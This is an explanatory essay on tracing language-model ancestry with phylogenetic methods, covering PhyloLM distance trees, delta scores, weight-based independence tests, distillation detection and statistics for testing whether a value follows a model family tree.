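In general, a model that lies between two others will tend to get a negative branch. If each model is an arrow whose coordinates are its probabilities, S is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The angles are about 9 degrees between A and B, 46 between B and C, and 54 between A and C, so B lies almost directly between the other two. But −log S grows roughly with the square of a small angle, so its value for one large angle is greater than the total for two smaller angles that add up to it.

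### Checking whether the distances fit a tree

Neighbour joining produces a tree from any table of distances, whether or not the models have a tree-like history. Biologists can check whether the distances fit a tree by taking four tips at a time. Four models can be paired off in three ways, and each way gives a sum of two distances. On a tree with A and B at one end and C and E at the other, the distance from A to B plus the distance from C to E leaves out the middle branch. The other two sums each include it twice, so they must be equal. *Computational Tools for Evaluating Phylogenetic and Hierarchical Clustering Trees* (2010) gives *Buneman's four-point condition* as the requirement that the two largest of the three sums are equal for every set of four tips.

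Real data almost always violate this condition, as *A Stochastic Local Search algorithm for distance-based phylogeny reconstruction* (2010) notes, so the practical question is by how much. Holland, Huber and colleagues (2002), in *δ Plots*, introduced a way to measure this before drawing any tree. For four tips, the delta score is

δ = (largest sum − middle sum) ÷ (largest sum − smallest sum)

A score of 0 means a perfect fit to a tree, and a score of 1 means the worst possible fit. Researchers average the score over all sets of four. For comparison, *Spatial Structure of Evolutionary Models of Dialects in Contact* (Murawaki, 2015) cites scores of 0.22 for the vocabulary of Indo-European languages and 0.41 for Polynesian languages.

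In the example with four models, the sums are 0.030, 0.811 and 0.815, so delta is about 0.005. This score is nearly perfect, even though any tree containing A, B and C needs a negative branch. Delta scores test whether the branching pattern is consistent but can miss impossible branch lengths, so both are worth checking.

High scores can come from parallel evolution, from horizontal transfer, or from recombination, in which one sequence combines pieces of two others. Holland and colleagues could also rank species by how badly they fitted, and removing the worst ones made the estimated trees more accurate. In simulations, they identified a single recombinant from the distances alone, provided its parents were different enough and neither had contributed nearly all of its sequence. The nearest equivalent among language models is a merged model, but developers usually merge close relatives,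 and those merges are hard to detect this way.

Yax and colleagues built trees directly from distances without reporting delta scores, though they warn that the trees are only a way to visualize the similarities. Researchers who apply these methods to culture tend to be more careful. *How oral traditions develop*, for example, first checked whether a tree suited the recorded versions of an Andean folktale, and found a star-shaped pattern with little sign of branching.

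A low delta score would not prove descent either. Murawaki simulated dialects that never split from one another and shared words only through contact. Over 1,000 steps, each dialect occasionally invented words and adopted others from its neighbours, with larger populations having more influence. He found that the dialects could look tree-like if the network of contacts was shaped like a tree, as when small dialects surround a large centre. Language models would have a similar arrangement if many developers trained their models on the output of one popular model.

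Distances can fit a tree reasonably well even when it is not the tree we want to reconstruct, and music is a real example. *Global musical diversity is largely independent of linguistic and genetic histories* reports delta scores between 0.25 and 0.40 for features of musical style, within the range for vocabularies, yet the music mostly did not follow the ancestry of the people or of their languages.

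### The trees of known and unknown models

Yax and colleagues first tested PhyloLM on nine models from the Mistral family whose developers had disclosed the parent models. Four of the nine were ancestors of the others, so the researchers ran the method on the remaining five. Two of these came from OpenChat, two from OpenHermes and one from Zephyr, three models that all came from Mistral 7B. PhyloLM recovered the true tree with the maths prompts. With the programming prompts, it recovered the right branching but put the root in the wrong place.

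This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding. Five models can branch in only 15 ways if we ignore the root, so a random guess would be right one time in 15. The models also belonged to a single family, with short and well-separated branches.

The larger study covered 111 open models and 45 closed ones. Yax and colleagues drew one tree for the models that could continue a prompt directly, which were the open models and 14 of OpenAI's older ones, and another for those available only through a chat interface. In the first tree, the Llama models formed clear clusters by version and size, and Mistral, Qwen and Bloom each had a cluster too. The method recovered these real groupings from a few characters of text per query, without any information about names or developers.

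PhyloLM separated other families less clearly. On the maths prompts, it mixed together Meta's OPT, EleutherAI's Pythia, some of the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi and several early GPT-3 models. Yax and colleagues attribute this to Common Crawl, since the developers of OPT, Pythia and the Falcon model nearest to OPT each used a version of it. They suggest that OpenAI may have used it for those GPT-3 models too. The models did not share any weights, so if this explanation is right, PhyloLM was detecting a shared corpus.

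There is some reason for caution, as these were mostly older and weaker models, which may have resembled each other partly because they made similar mistakes. The maths prompts also came from Common Crawl, so they were well suited to revealing similarities among models trained on it. On the programming prompts, Pythia had its own branch, while OPT, GPT-3 and some Falcon models still overlapped, but to a lesser degree.

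The tree for chat models put Google's PaLM and Gemini models on one branch and Claude on another. OpenAI's GPT-4 models fell into two very different groups, divided at the November 2023 version. Yax and colleagues infer that OpenAI changed its training methods around then. Claude 3 resembled Google's models on the programming prompts but not on the maths prompts. They suggest this might reflect similar programming data or text generated by another model. Nobody outside the companies could check these explanations.

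### Living ancestors, missing roots and chat interfaces

Neighbour joining puts every item at the tip of a branch, which suits species whose ancestors are extinct. But the larger study included Mistral 7B as well as its descendants Zephyr and OpenChat, and PhyloLM placed it at a tip alongside them. A reader who didn't know its history would think Mistral 7B shared an ancestor with the other two, when it is actually their ancestor.

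In principle, an ancestor should stand out because its branch has almost no length, provided its descendants changed in unrelated ways. For small changes, the distance between two fine-tunes is then close to the sum of their distances from the parent, so the parent sits at the branching point. But if both fine-tunes were trained toward the same behavior, such as answering politely and declining political questions, they will be closer to each other than that sum. The tree will then show the parent on a branch of its own and the fine-tunes as descendants of a later ancestor that never existed. Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models on Hugging Face resemble each other more than they resemble their parent in their metadata, so this kind of parallel change may be common.

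PhyloLM cannot show which of two models came first, because the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A. Neighbour joining produces an unrooted tree, so the root has to be chosen by a separate method. One common method places the root halfway along the longest path between two tips. *LLM DNA* (2025), which compares its own later method with PhyloLM, uses this approach. It works only if the lineages have changed at roughly equal rates, and a single heavily fine-tuned model can shift the root toward that model. Yax and colleagues left their large trees unrooted.

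Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, give an idea of how much of a family tree output similarity can recover when ancestors are included. They built small families by repeatedly fine-tuning one base model, so they knew every parent. They compared their own method with a baseline that isn't PhyloLM but relies on the same sort of evidence. For this baseline, they measured the distance between two models by how often their top predictions differed, linked the models into the tree with the smallest total distance, and then supplied the true root. The baseline identified the correct parent for 62% of the models when the test text came from the fine-tuning data, and for 51% when it was new text of the same kind. Naming the base model as every model's parent was right 32% of the time.

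Chat interfaces cause a more practical problem, because they surround each prompt with markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. The model then answers the text instead of continuing it. Given the prompt "Thank you for visiting nature", the first Llama model continued with "gift", but GPT-4 began with "You'", presumably the start of "You're welcome". So in the analogy, the two models no longer have the same gene.

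The effect is large enough to make one model look like two different ones. Yax and colleagues included Mistral 7B twice, once running directly and once through the company's chat interface, and the two did not appear close together when all the models were in one tree. They therefore kept the models run directly apart from those reached through chat. Even within the chat group, models from one company may look related partly because the company formats their prompts in the same way. PhyloLM works least well on most leading closed models because they are available only through chat, and these are the models whose shared values people most want to explain.

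### Predicting benchmark scores

Yax and colleagues also tested whether the similarities could predict a model's performance. They compressed each model's list of similarities to the other models into 15 numbers and fitted a formula to predict its benchmark score from them. To prevent the formula from just learning that Llama models, for example, tend to score well, they fitted it on every family but one and tested it on the remaining one. They did this for six benchmarks and both sets of prompts.

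Averaged over these 12 combinations, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.68, so the predictions accounted for a little under half of the variation between models. The highest correlation was 0.88, for MMLU, and the lowest was 0.43, for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Both used the maths prompts. Within single families the correlation averaged 0.64, but individual results varied widely and some families had only five models.

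This is a useful way to estimate ability with little compute. Yax and colleagues rightly present it as evidence that the distance is meaningful, but it is also evidence that the distance depends on something besides ancestry. The formula used to predict the scores of Qwen models had been fitted on Llama, Mistral and other families that did not share Qwen's weights. It still distinguished strong Qwen models from weak ones, presumably because strong models from any family continue mathematical text in similar ways. Shared training text might explain why some families resemble each other, but it doesn't easily explain why the formula could rank models within a family, since those models often had much the same training text and differed mainly in size.

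### Resemblance is not descent

PhyloLM's most serious limit is that convergence makes the distance smaller just as shared ancestry does. If the prompts about kettles and cars in the example with models A, B and C were two multiplication problems, and the first continuation in each pair were the right answer, A and B would be fairly good at arithmetic and C would be worse. The probabilities would not change, so A and B would still be 0.013 apart. But they would agree because each had learned to get the right answer, which any two competent models would do. A shared preference for "stove" over "hob" would be better evidence of shared American training text, because nothing about kettles makes "stove" correct.

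The formula gives equal weight to agreement that models inherited and agreement they reached independently, so a tree built from maths prompts can mislead, just as one based on fins and flippers can wrongly group dolphins with fish. Yax and colleagues chose mathematics and programming partly because these abilities matter in current research, but a prompt with a right answer provides poor evidence of ancestry. Arbitrary details such as favourite names, odd spellings or the order of items in a list would work better. On the *PhyloLM* website, the researchers describe the tool as comparing models by "behavioral similarity", which is more accurate than calling the result a phylogeny.

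In some of PhyloLM's own results, the distances don't match how the models' weights descend. On the programming prompts, the base model Falcon 7B was closer to the larger Falcon 40B than to the instruction-tuned version of Falcon 7B. The instruction-tuned model descends directly from Falcon 7B, while the 40B model started from its own random weights. Google's Gemma 2B and 7B, also trained from scratch, were closer to each other than to their own instruction-tuned versions. These results are not exactly mistakes if a shared corpus counts as an ancestor, because the larger and smaller models had the same developer and probably much of the same training text.

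Models that share an ancestor can also be dissimilar. The chat version of the smallest Qwen1.5 model had very little similarity to any other model in the study, and Yax and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made it forget much of what it had learned. The distance between two models therefore can't by itself establish or rule out a common ancestor.

PhyloLM is most reliable for close relatives. Two fine-tunes of one Mistral model may share hundreds of arbitrary habits, and unrelated models are very unlikely to acquire the same ones independently. The longer branches, which connect models from different companies, are based on much weaker resemblances that could as easily come from training on the same text, distillation or similar ability. Deciding whether Claude and ChatGPT inherited a shared value or arrived at it separately depends on these longer branches.

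Suppose that several companies each train their models for honesty, and the capable models learn it well. Those models all advise the doctor to tell her patient the truth, while weaker models give inconsistent advice. A researcher builds a tree using PhyloLM's maths prompts, and the capable models end up near one another because they are all good at maths. The honest advice then appears to follow the tree, so the researcher concludes that the models inherited it, although each company produced it separately. She built the tree from characters other than the value she was testing, as any such test requires, but this didn't prevent the error because ability affected both the maths and the advice.

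## Other evidence of model ancestry

Researchers also use other methods to compare models, and they often describe the results in terms of "lineage" or "provenance". Some measure how similarly two models behave. Others test whether one model started from another's weights, or look for signs that it learned from another's output. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others, because unrelated models can behave alike and a fine-tuned model can behave very differently from its parent.

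### Measuring behaviour in more detail

*LLM DNA*, by Zhaomin Wu and colleagues, compares whole replies, whereas PhyloLM compares only the first few characters of each continuation. Wu and colleagues gave 305 models the same 600 prompts, 100 from each of six standard benchmarks. They then used a sentence-embedding model to convert each reply into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. One model's 600 lists can contain more than two million numbers in total. A random projection reduces these to 128 numbers, which Wu and colleagues call the model's DNA.

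In a random projection, each of the 128 numbers is a weighted sum of all the original ones, with weights drawn at random. A theorem called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that enough of these sums will very probably keep the distances between models roughly intact. Wu and colleagues use it to prove that a DNA meeting their definition exists. The definition is a two-sided condition on every pair of models:

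c₁ × difference in behaviour ≤ distance between DNAs ≤ c₂ × difference in behaviour

The difference in behaviour is a kind of average difference between the two models' outputs over all possible inputs, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. If c₁ is 0.9 and c₂ is 1.1, two models whose behaviour differs by 10 units must have DNAs between 9 and 11 units apart. So models have similar DNA if and only if they behave alike.

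Wu and colleagues define a model's "DNA" so that models that behave similarly have similar DNA, whatever their ancestry. They prove that this DNA is "inherited", but they define evolution as any change that keeps a model's behaviour within a set distance of where it started. The proof therefore shows only what the definition of DNA already requires. Two unrelated models that behaved identically would have identical DNA. In biological terms, this DNA describes the phenotype, an organism's observable traits, rather than its genes.

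DNA might still identify relatives in practice. To test this, Wu and colleagues took 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face records as related and 83 random pairs, which they treated as unrelated. They trained a classifier on four-fifths of the pairs, tested it on the rest, and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random related pair above a random unrelated one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the main comparison, the best version of DNA scored 0.992 and PhyloLM scored 0.788.

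Random pairs make an easy test, so this nearly perfect result is less impressive than it sounds. Two models picked at random from 305 will usually differ in size, age, ability and purpose, so a classifier can tell them from a parent and its fine-tune just by checking whether they are alike. A random sample will contain few of the hard cases, which are unrelated models that behave alike, such as two coding models of the same size from different companies. The best accuracy fell from 93% to 87% when the test included only models that split text into fragments in the same way, which makes related and unrelated pairs harder to tell apart.

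Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes may be of this kind. It labelled several pairs of models as related that Hugging Face does not record as related, and Wu and colleagues list examples as "undocumented relationships". Many are pairs of Qwen models, which could well be related because Alibaba made both. But the examples also include a Falcon model paired with Qwen2.5-Coder, and a small fine-tune of Qwen3 paired with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The models in each of these two pairs come from different companies and families. They may behave alike without being related, so calling them relatives assumes what the test was supposed to establish.

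More encouragingly, DNA identified related pairs about as well when Wu and colleagues repeated the test with prompts made of 100 random words. These prompts have no right answer, so two models are less likely to respond similarly just because both are capable.

DNA distances are no better than PhyloLM's as a measure of time or training. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 10 maths examples moved its DNA by 0.69, while fine-tuning it on 10,000 moved it by 0.80. Some of the 0.69 may be noise, since the models' replies vary between runs.

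### A map of a thousand models

Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, compared models without having them write anything. They took 10,000 short passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and calculated the logarithm of the probability that each of 1,018 models gives to each passage. They then subtracted each model's average and each passage's average. The 10,000 remaining numbers are the model's coordinates on a map, where distance approximates a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

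2 × KL(A, B) ≈ variance, over the passages, of (log-probability under A − log-probability under B)

If model A gives every passage a log-probability exactly 20 higher than model B does, the variance of the differences is zero and the two models occupy the same point. A model therefore does not look distant just because it predicts every kind of text better. This removes only some of the influence of ability. The coordinates still predicted models' average scores on six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.95, even for types of model that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula.

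Close relatives usually appear together on the map. Nine of the ten nearest neighbours of Llama 3 8B have "Llama 3" in their names. But Google made CodeGemma 2B by training a Gemma model further on code, and none of its ten nearest neighbours is a Gemma model. They are all coding models from other developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Salesforce. Someone who read the map as a family tree would put CodeGemma in the wrong family. The coding models may be similar because they all predict code or because they learned from the same public code, and the map doesn't show which.

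The map contains some evidence of shared training text. Models trained on the Pile gave its passages higher probabilities than expected from their benchmark scores. Oyama and colleagues treat this as contamination, because it makes the models look better at predicting text than they are. The same effect could help to identify models trained on a common corpus when their developers have not disclosed one.

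### Tests on the weights

Comparing weights is a much better way to find out whether one model started from another model's weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis, or default assumption, that two models started from separate random weights. They count two models as independent even if both were trained on identical text or one was trained on the other's output.

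The tests rely on the order of a model's hidden units, which is arbitrary. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and each one computes a number and passes it on. If we swap units 5 and 900 and move their connections with them, the model's outputs stay exactly the same. Suppose unit 5 in some model responds to French text. With different random starting weights, unit 900 might have done so instead. But a fine-tune starts as an exact copy of its parent, so its unit for French will probably still be unit 5.

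Zhu and colleagues make many copies of the first model, each with its units shuffled. The same training was as likely to produce any of these copies as the original, because every ordering of the random starting weights is equally likely and standard training methods treat all units alike. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable with the original. The researchers then compare the original and each copy with the second model, position by position. If the two models are independent, the original is no more likely than any copy to be the most similar to the second model. With 99 copies, the original ranks first with a probability of exactly 1 in 100, which gives a p-value of 0.01. The test doesn't require training another model or estimating how similar unrelated models normally are.

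Much smaller p-values would require an enormous number of copies, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a shortcut. It matches each unit in the first model with a different unit in the second, making the matched units as similar as possible overall. It then measures whether matched units have the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation. For n units, this is

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

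If each of four units matches the unit in the same position in the other model, every difference is 0 and r is 1. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 match units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 4, and r is 0. For independent models, every possible matching is equally likely, so the probability of getting a given r by chance is known. The researchers calculate a p-value for each layer and combine them.

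They tested the shortcut on 21 models that share the design of the 7-billion-parameter Llama but descend from six separately trained base models. Of the 210 pairs, 69 had a common ancestor, and the shortcut gave extremely small p-values for all 69. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model that was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

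Comparing the same models' outputs did not reliably distinguish related models from unrelated ones. Meta's Code Llama started from the weights of Llama 2. The original Llama and Amber each started from their own random weights, yet their outputs were closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama's were.

The tests can isolate weight descent because their reasoning makes no assumption about training data. A shared corpus or teacher may lead two models to develop similar units, but there is no reason for those units to be in the same order. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, with different starting weights and the text in a different order. They applied four tests at four stages of training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests.

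For the same reason, the tests can't detect distillation. A student that starts from its own random weights has its own order of units, however closely it imitates the teacher. Even if it learned all its opinions about honesty from the teacher's text, the tests would still classify the two models as independent. The tests can establish that two models' weights descend from a common ancestor, but they can't show that a value arose separately in each model.

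A developer could hide a model's origin from the shortcut by shuffling its units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a more robust test. In most recent models, each of these units has two sets of incoming weights and multiplies the results, so any shuffle that preserves the outputs should have to move both sets together. The test matches the units of two models twice, once for each set, and checks whether the two matchings agree, which should happen only by chance if the models are independent. The researchers have not proved that the test gives exact p-values, but its results for 141 independent pairs were spread about as evenly as p-values should be. The test still detected a fine-tune of Llama 2 after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

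The robust test also works on models with different designs, and on parts of models. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 models. Another comparison found that StripedHyena, a hybrid model, shares some but not all of its components with Mistral 7B. So weight descent can apply to only part of a model.

### Provenance without the weights

Outsiders can't run these tests on ChatGPT or Claude, because the companies don't publish the weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) try to detect whether one model descends from another using only their outputs. They send the same random prompts to a suspected child, its suspected parent and a set of control models, and count how often the child's most likely next token matches that of each other model. They conclude that the child descends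 from the suspected parent only if those two agree significantly more often than the child agrees with any control.

The significance of a given rate of agreement depends on how often unrelated models agree. Suppose the child and the suspected parent agree on 60% of 1,000 prompts. If the child agrees with the closest control on 45%, the gap is nearly seven times its standard error and is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the control figure is 58%, the gap is less than one standard error and the test supports no conclusion.

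Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to 4 billion parameters. It found 80 to 90% of the real cases of descent, and 90 to 95% of its positive results were correct. These are good results for a method that needs only one word fragment per prompt.

These tests depend on the choice of controls, however. Nikolić and colleagues warn that two medical models may agree because they have similar data and the same subject. If the controls are all general-purpose models, the test will wrongly indicate descent. The test can also miss real descent if one of the controls is an undisclosed descendant of the suspected parent, because the child will then agree with that control too. Their experiments used every pretrained model in the collection as a control, without trying to match the suspected parent's purpose.

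*Stemma* (2026) counts two models as unrelated unless they are the same model or derivation links them, even if they have similar architecture, training or performance. To meet this strict standard, a test needs controls that resemble the suspected parent in everything except descent. For a question about values, suitable controls would be assistants with similar post-training but different starting weights.

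### Tracing a student's teacher

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher, the model whose output it was trained on, from the student's text. The students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, trained on the output of five larger models. The most obvious methods, which compared the words or meaning of the student's text with those of each candidate teacher's, did little better than guessing. The researchers also expected each teacher to assign a high probability to its own student's text, but Gemma assigned a low probability to some of its student's summaries.

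Grammatical patterns worked better. The researchers labelled each word by its part of speech and listed the most common sequences of four, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition. A classifier that learned which sequences each teacher tends to use could identify the teacher from the student's text with roughly 50 to 70% accuracy, depending on the task, compared with 20% for random guessing. The classifier can only choose from a fixed list of teachers, so it will name one even if the real teacher isn't on the list. Wadhwa and colleagues also point out that teachers trained on the same data may leave similar traces in their students.

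A more accurate method uses an earlier version of the student. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student's loss on each candidate's text with the earlier version's. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text:

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the student

Suppose the student's loss is 0.9 on text from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.7 on text from Llama. The lower loss could mean that Llama was the teacher, or only that its text is easier to predict. If the losses of an earlier version of the student were 1.3 and 0.7, the student has improved only on R1's text, so R1 is more likely to be the teacher. Subtracting the student's losses from the earlier version's removes any resemblance that existed before the student's latest training.

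The researchers trained 24 students themselves, each on the output of one of three teachers, and kept the 19 whose performance improved. They added a fourth candidate that had taught none of the students, and the method identified the right teacher for all 19. When they used only the student's loss, without using the student's earlier version, they got the wrong teacher for every student of two of the three teachers. The method also correctly identified DeepSeek-R1, from a list of ten candidates, as the teacher of seven publicly released students. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its written reasoning, they could not identify it for any of these seven. This is a serious limitation because many closed models hide their reasoning.

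It is harder to tell whether any candidate was the teacher at all. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold for how far ahead the top candidate must be. A threshold based on other students of R1 gave the right answer in 26 of 28 cases. In the experiments with three teachers, a threshold based on two of them was right in only 46 of the 76 cases that involved the third, compared with about 38 for guessing. When the researchers removed the right teacher from the list, the full test named a wrong one for five of the 19 students.

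Arbitrary habits can also be evidence of ancestry. Rawat and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusually many characters outside the basic English set. Four student models trained on o1's text picked up a measurable preference for these characters, and each showed it more strongly than any of the control models.

Sam Paech, an independent developer, applies similar reasoning to words. His slop-forensics toolkit lists the words that each model overuses compared with human writers, and treats each word's presence on a list as a trait. It then looks for the tree that requires the fewest changes in these traits, a method that biologists call parsimony. In 2025 Paech reported that an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 favoured words similar to those of Google's Gemini. He suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's output to training on Gemini's. If he was right, the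 model's position in the tree changed because it was trained on a different model's output, but a tree can show this only as a change of ancestor. Models might also pick up fashionable words from the web without distillation.

### Two claims of derivation

There is convincing evidence that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2 70B. Zhu and colleagues compared the two models' weights and obtained a p-value too small for the computer to represent accurately. When they compared Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin, which have the same design and size, the p-values were 0.57 and 0.54, so not all models of this kind share the similarity between Miqu and Llama 2. The test doesn't show which model came first, but Meta had released Llama 2 before Miqu leaked, and Mistral's chief executive acknowledged that his company had built Miqu from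 Llama 2.

The evidence about Alibaba's QwQ-32B is much weaker. Alibaba released a preview version in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the full QwQ-32B followed in March. Rawat and colleagues used the preview as the earlier version and found that R1 matched best among the candidates, by a wide margin. They say this raises the possibility that Alibaba trained QwQ-32B on R1's output, but call the analysis preliminary.

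The same result might have occurred without any copying. Using the preview as a reference removes older similarities, but not changes that the two companies made separately in the same direction. Both QwQ and R1 work through problems in long written chains of reasoning. Further training in this style could have made QwQ-32B better at predicting R1's text even if Alibaba never used that text. The experiments with known teachers don't rule this out, because every student in them learned from a teacher's text rather than developing a similar style through its own training. A third company's reasoning model, known not to have trained on R1's output, would be a useful control. If it also predicted R1's text much better than its own earlier version did, the evidence that QwQ-32B copied R1 would be very weak.

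Rawat and colleagues also looked for a teacher of R1 itself. OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview both ranked near the top of the candidates. This is consistent with OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek trained on its models' output, but the three companies could also have produced this result by training reasoning models in similar ways. One of the paper's six authors works at OpenAI, which is another reason to check the result independently.

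## Testing whether a value follows the family tree

Suppose a researcher asks 20 models about the doctor with the grim diagnosis, and 17 advise telling the patient. If those 17 all descend from one base model, the advice may have arisen only once. If they come from several separately trained base models, it may have arisen several times, which would be much better evidence that something about training favours it. She can judge which is more likely by comparing the models' answers with what she knows about their ancestry. Biologists have statistical methods for this, and linguists and anthropologists have borrowed them.

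### How many observations there really are

In 1889 Francis Galton pointed out a flaw in studies that compare customs across societies. Two societies may share a marriage custom because they inherited it from a common ancestor or because one copied the other, and in either case they are not two separate pieces of evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, describe how linguists spent decades dealing with it by discarding data. Some kept only one language from each family, but such samples were often too small for statistics and still not fully independent.

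The error is easy to make. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, plotted data that appeared to show a very strong trend for languages with more speakers to have more distinct speech sounds. But small languages and small sets of sounds are both concentrated in the Americas, Australia and Oceania. Within each large region the trend was weak, and in some regions it was reversed.

Biologists before 1985 rarely considered ancestry when they chose species or analysed data, according to *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology* (Huey, Garland and Turelli, 2019). That changed after *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) showed how ignoring ancestry could mislead them. Felsenstein simulated two traits in 40 species, split into two groups of 20 close relatives. The traits were uncorrelated within each group, but the groups happened to differ in their averages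 for both. An ordinary regression treated the species as 40 independent points and found a statistically significant relationship between the traits. Felsenstein calculated that the effective number of independent points was closer to three than 40.

The same thing could happen with 20 fine-tunes of Llama and 20 of Qwen. If the Llama models were larger on average and also more candid, a regression would suggest that size makes models candid, even though the sample would contain little more than one comparison, between Llama and Qwen.

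There is a simple formula for the case where all the models are equally related. Suppose n models have scores with the same variance, and the correlation between any two of them is r. The average of their scores is then as uncertain as the average of this many independent models:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 20 models and r = 0.8, the effective number is 20 ÷ 16.2, or about 1.2. Adding more relatives hardly helps, since even a thousand would count as only 1.25. But if the 20 models came from four unrelated families of five, with the same correlation within each family, each family would count as 1.19 and the whole sample as about 4.8. A researcher who can test one more model should therefore usually choose one from a new family.

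The correlation r in this formula describes how relatives would vary together if developers could rerun the whole history of training many times. Estimating it requires several families, because a single family shows only how its members differ from each other, not how far the whole family might have moved if its base model had turned out differently.

Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) applied Felsenstein's argument to AI models that learn from DNA and protein sequences. It estimated the effective number of sequences in thousands of sets of related proteins and found that it averaged roughly 40% of the actual number. The same warning about sample size applies equally to surveys of chatbots.

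### A tree and a score for each model

The researcher has to build her tree from evidence other than the value questions. If she built it from the models' answers to moral dilemmas, it would group the candid models together, and candour would appear to have arisen once. Felsenstein reported early signs that researchers who infer a tree from the traits they are studying can learn about the tree or about the traits, but not both. Developers' records and tests on the weights are the best sources. Distances between outputs, such as PhyloLM's, are a flawed substitute because they can group unrelated models that have similar abilities.

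If she is unsure about parts of the tree, repeating the analysis on several plausible trees is better than leaving the tree out. Macklin-Cordes and Round used 100 different trees of the Pama-Nyungan languages of Australia and checked whether their conclusions held on nearly all of them. They point out that an analysis with no tree is equivalent to one with a star-shaped tree, in which every case is equally related to every other. Few people would defend that as a description of language models.

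Unrelated families are easier to identify among models than among languages. Linguists suspect that many apparently unrelated language families had a common ancestor too long ago to detect. Models that started from separate random weights have no such ancestor, so researchers can treat their families as unrelated in weight descent.

Each score also needs an estimate of its sampling error. If a model advises telling the patient in 83 of 100 answers, the standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 100), or about 3.8 percentage points. Two siblings with the same leaning would typically differ by about five points by chance, which makes relatives look less alike than they are. If the true scores of the models in a survey have a standard deviation of 5 points, real differences account for only 64% of the observed variance. Even siblings with identical leanings would then have a correlation of about 0.64.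 Asking 400 times instead of 100 would raise that to about 0.88, but it would not remove errors caused by the wording of the dilemma.

Most of the methods below assume that a score can rise or fall without limit, which a percentage can't do. The usual remedy is to convert each percentage p to log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 83% becomes 1.6 and 99% becomes 4.6. The small numerical examples here use percentages to keep the arithmetic simple.

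### Measuring phylogenetic signal

Phylogenetic signal is the degree to which relatives resemble each other on a trait more than a random pair does. The standard measures compare the data with a simple theory of change called Brownian motion, in which a trait changes in many small random steps and lineages change independently after they split. Two models' scores should therefore vary together in proportion to the history they shared before the split. If two fine-tunes shared 80% of the path from the root of the tree, their expected correlation is 0.8.

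These expected values form a table, or matrix, with a row and a column for each model. Pagel's lambda is a number that multiplies every entry for two different models and leaves the diagonal unchanged. Relatives are as similar as the tree predicts when lambda is 1, and ancestry makes no difference when it is 0. The researcher finds the value of lambda that makes the observed scores most probable.

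Blomberg's K uses the same matrix but can go above 1. Its formula is

K = (MSE₀ ÷ MSE) ÷ (the value of MSE₀ ÷ MSE expected under Brownian motion)

MSE₀ is a mean squared error that measures how far the scores lie from their average. MSE measures the same thing after allowing for the resemblance the tree predicts. If relatives have similar scores, the predicted resemblance accounts for much of the variation, so MSE is small and K is large.

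Suppose two unrelated families have two models each, and siblings share 80% of their history. The four scores are 90, 88, 62 and 60, which average 75.

| Arrangement | Family 1 | Family 2 | MSE₀ | MSE | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings alike | 90, 88 | 62, 60 | 263 | 152 | 2.4 |
| Siblings unlike | 90, 60 | 88, 62 | 263 | 1,313 | 0.27 |

The expected ratio for this tree is 0.73. In the first arrangement the observed ratio is 1.73, so K is 2.4, and siblings are even more alike than Brownian motion predicts. In the second arrangement the observed ratio is 0.2, so K is 0.27.

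To check whether a value of K could be due to luck, the researcher shuffles the scores among the models many times and counts how often K comes out at least as high. There are only three ways to pair off four scores, so shuffling gives the highest possible K a third of the time. A K of 2.4 from four models is therefore not evidence that the trait follows the family tree. For comparison, Macklin-Cordes and Round cite a survey of 121 traits in plants and animals, in which K averaged 0.35 for behaviour, 0.54 for physiology and 0.83 for traits related to body size.

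For traits that are either present or absent, researchers can use a measure called D, whose scale runs in the opposite direction. A D of 0 matches Brownian motion, and a D of 1 means the trait is scattered at random over the tree. Macklin-Cordes and Round calculated D for a distinction that 157 of 216 Pama-Nyungan languages make between two kinds of consonant pronounced with the blade of the tongue. D was −0.44, so related languages were even more alike than Brownian motion would predict, although linguists had long emphasized that the distinction covers large continuous areas of Australia with little regard for family boundaries.

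Lambda is unreliable for trees with fewer than 20 tips, and D requires more than 50, so a survey of a dozen leading chatbots is too small for either measure.

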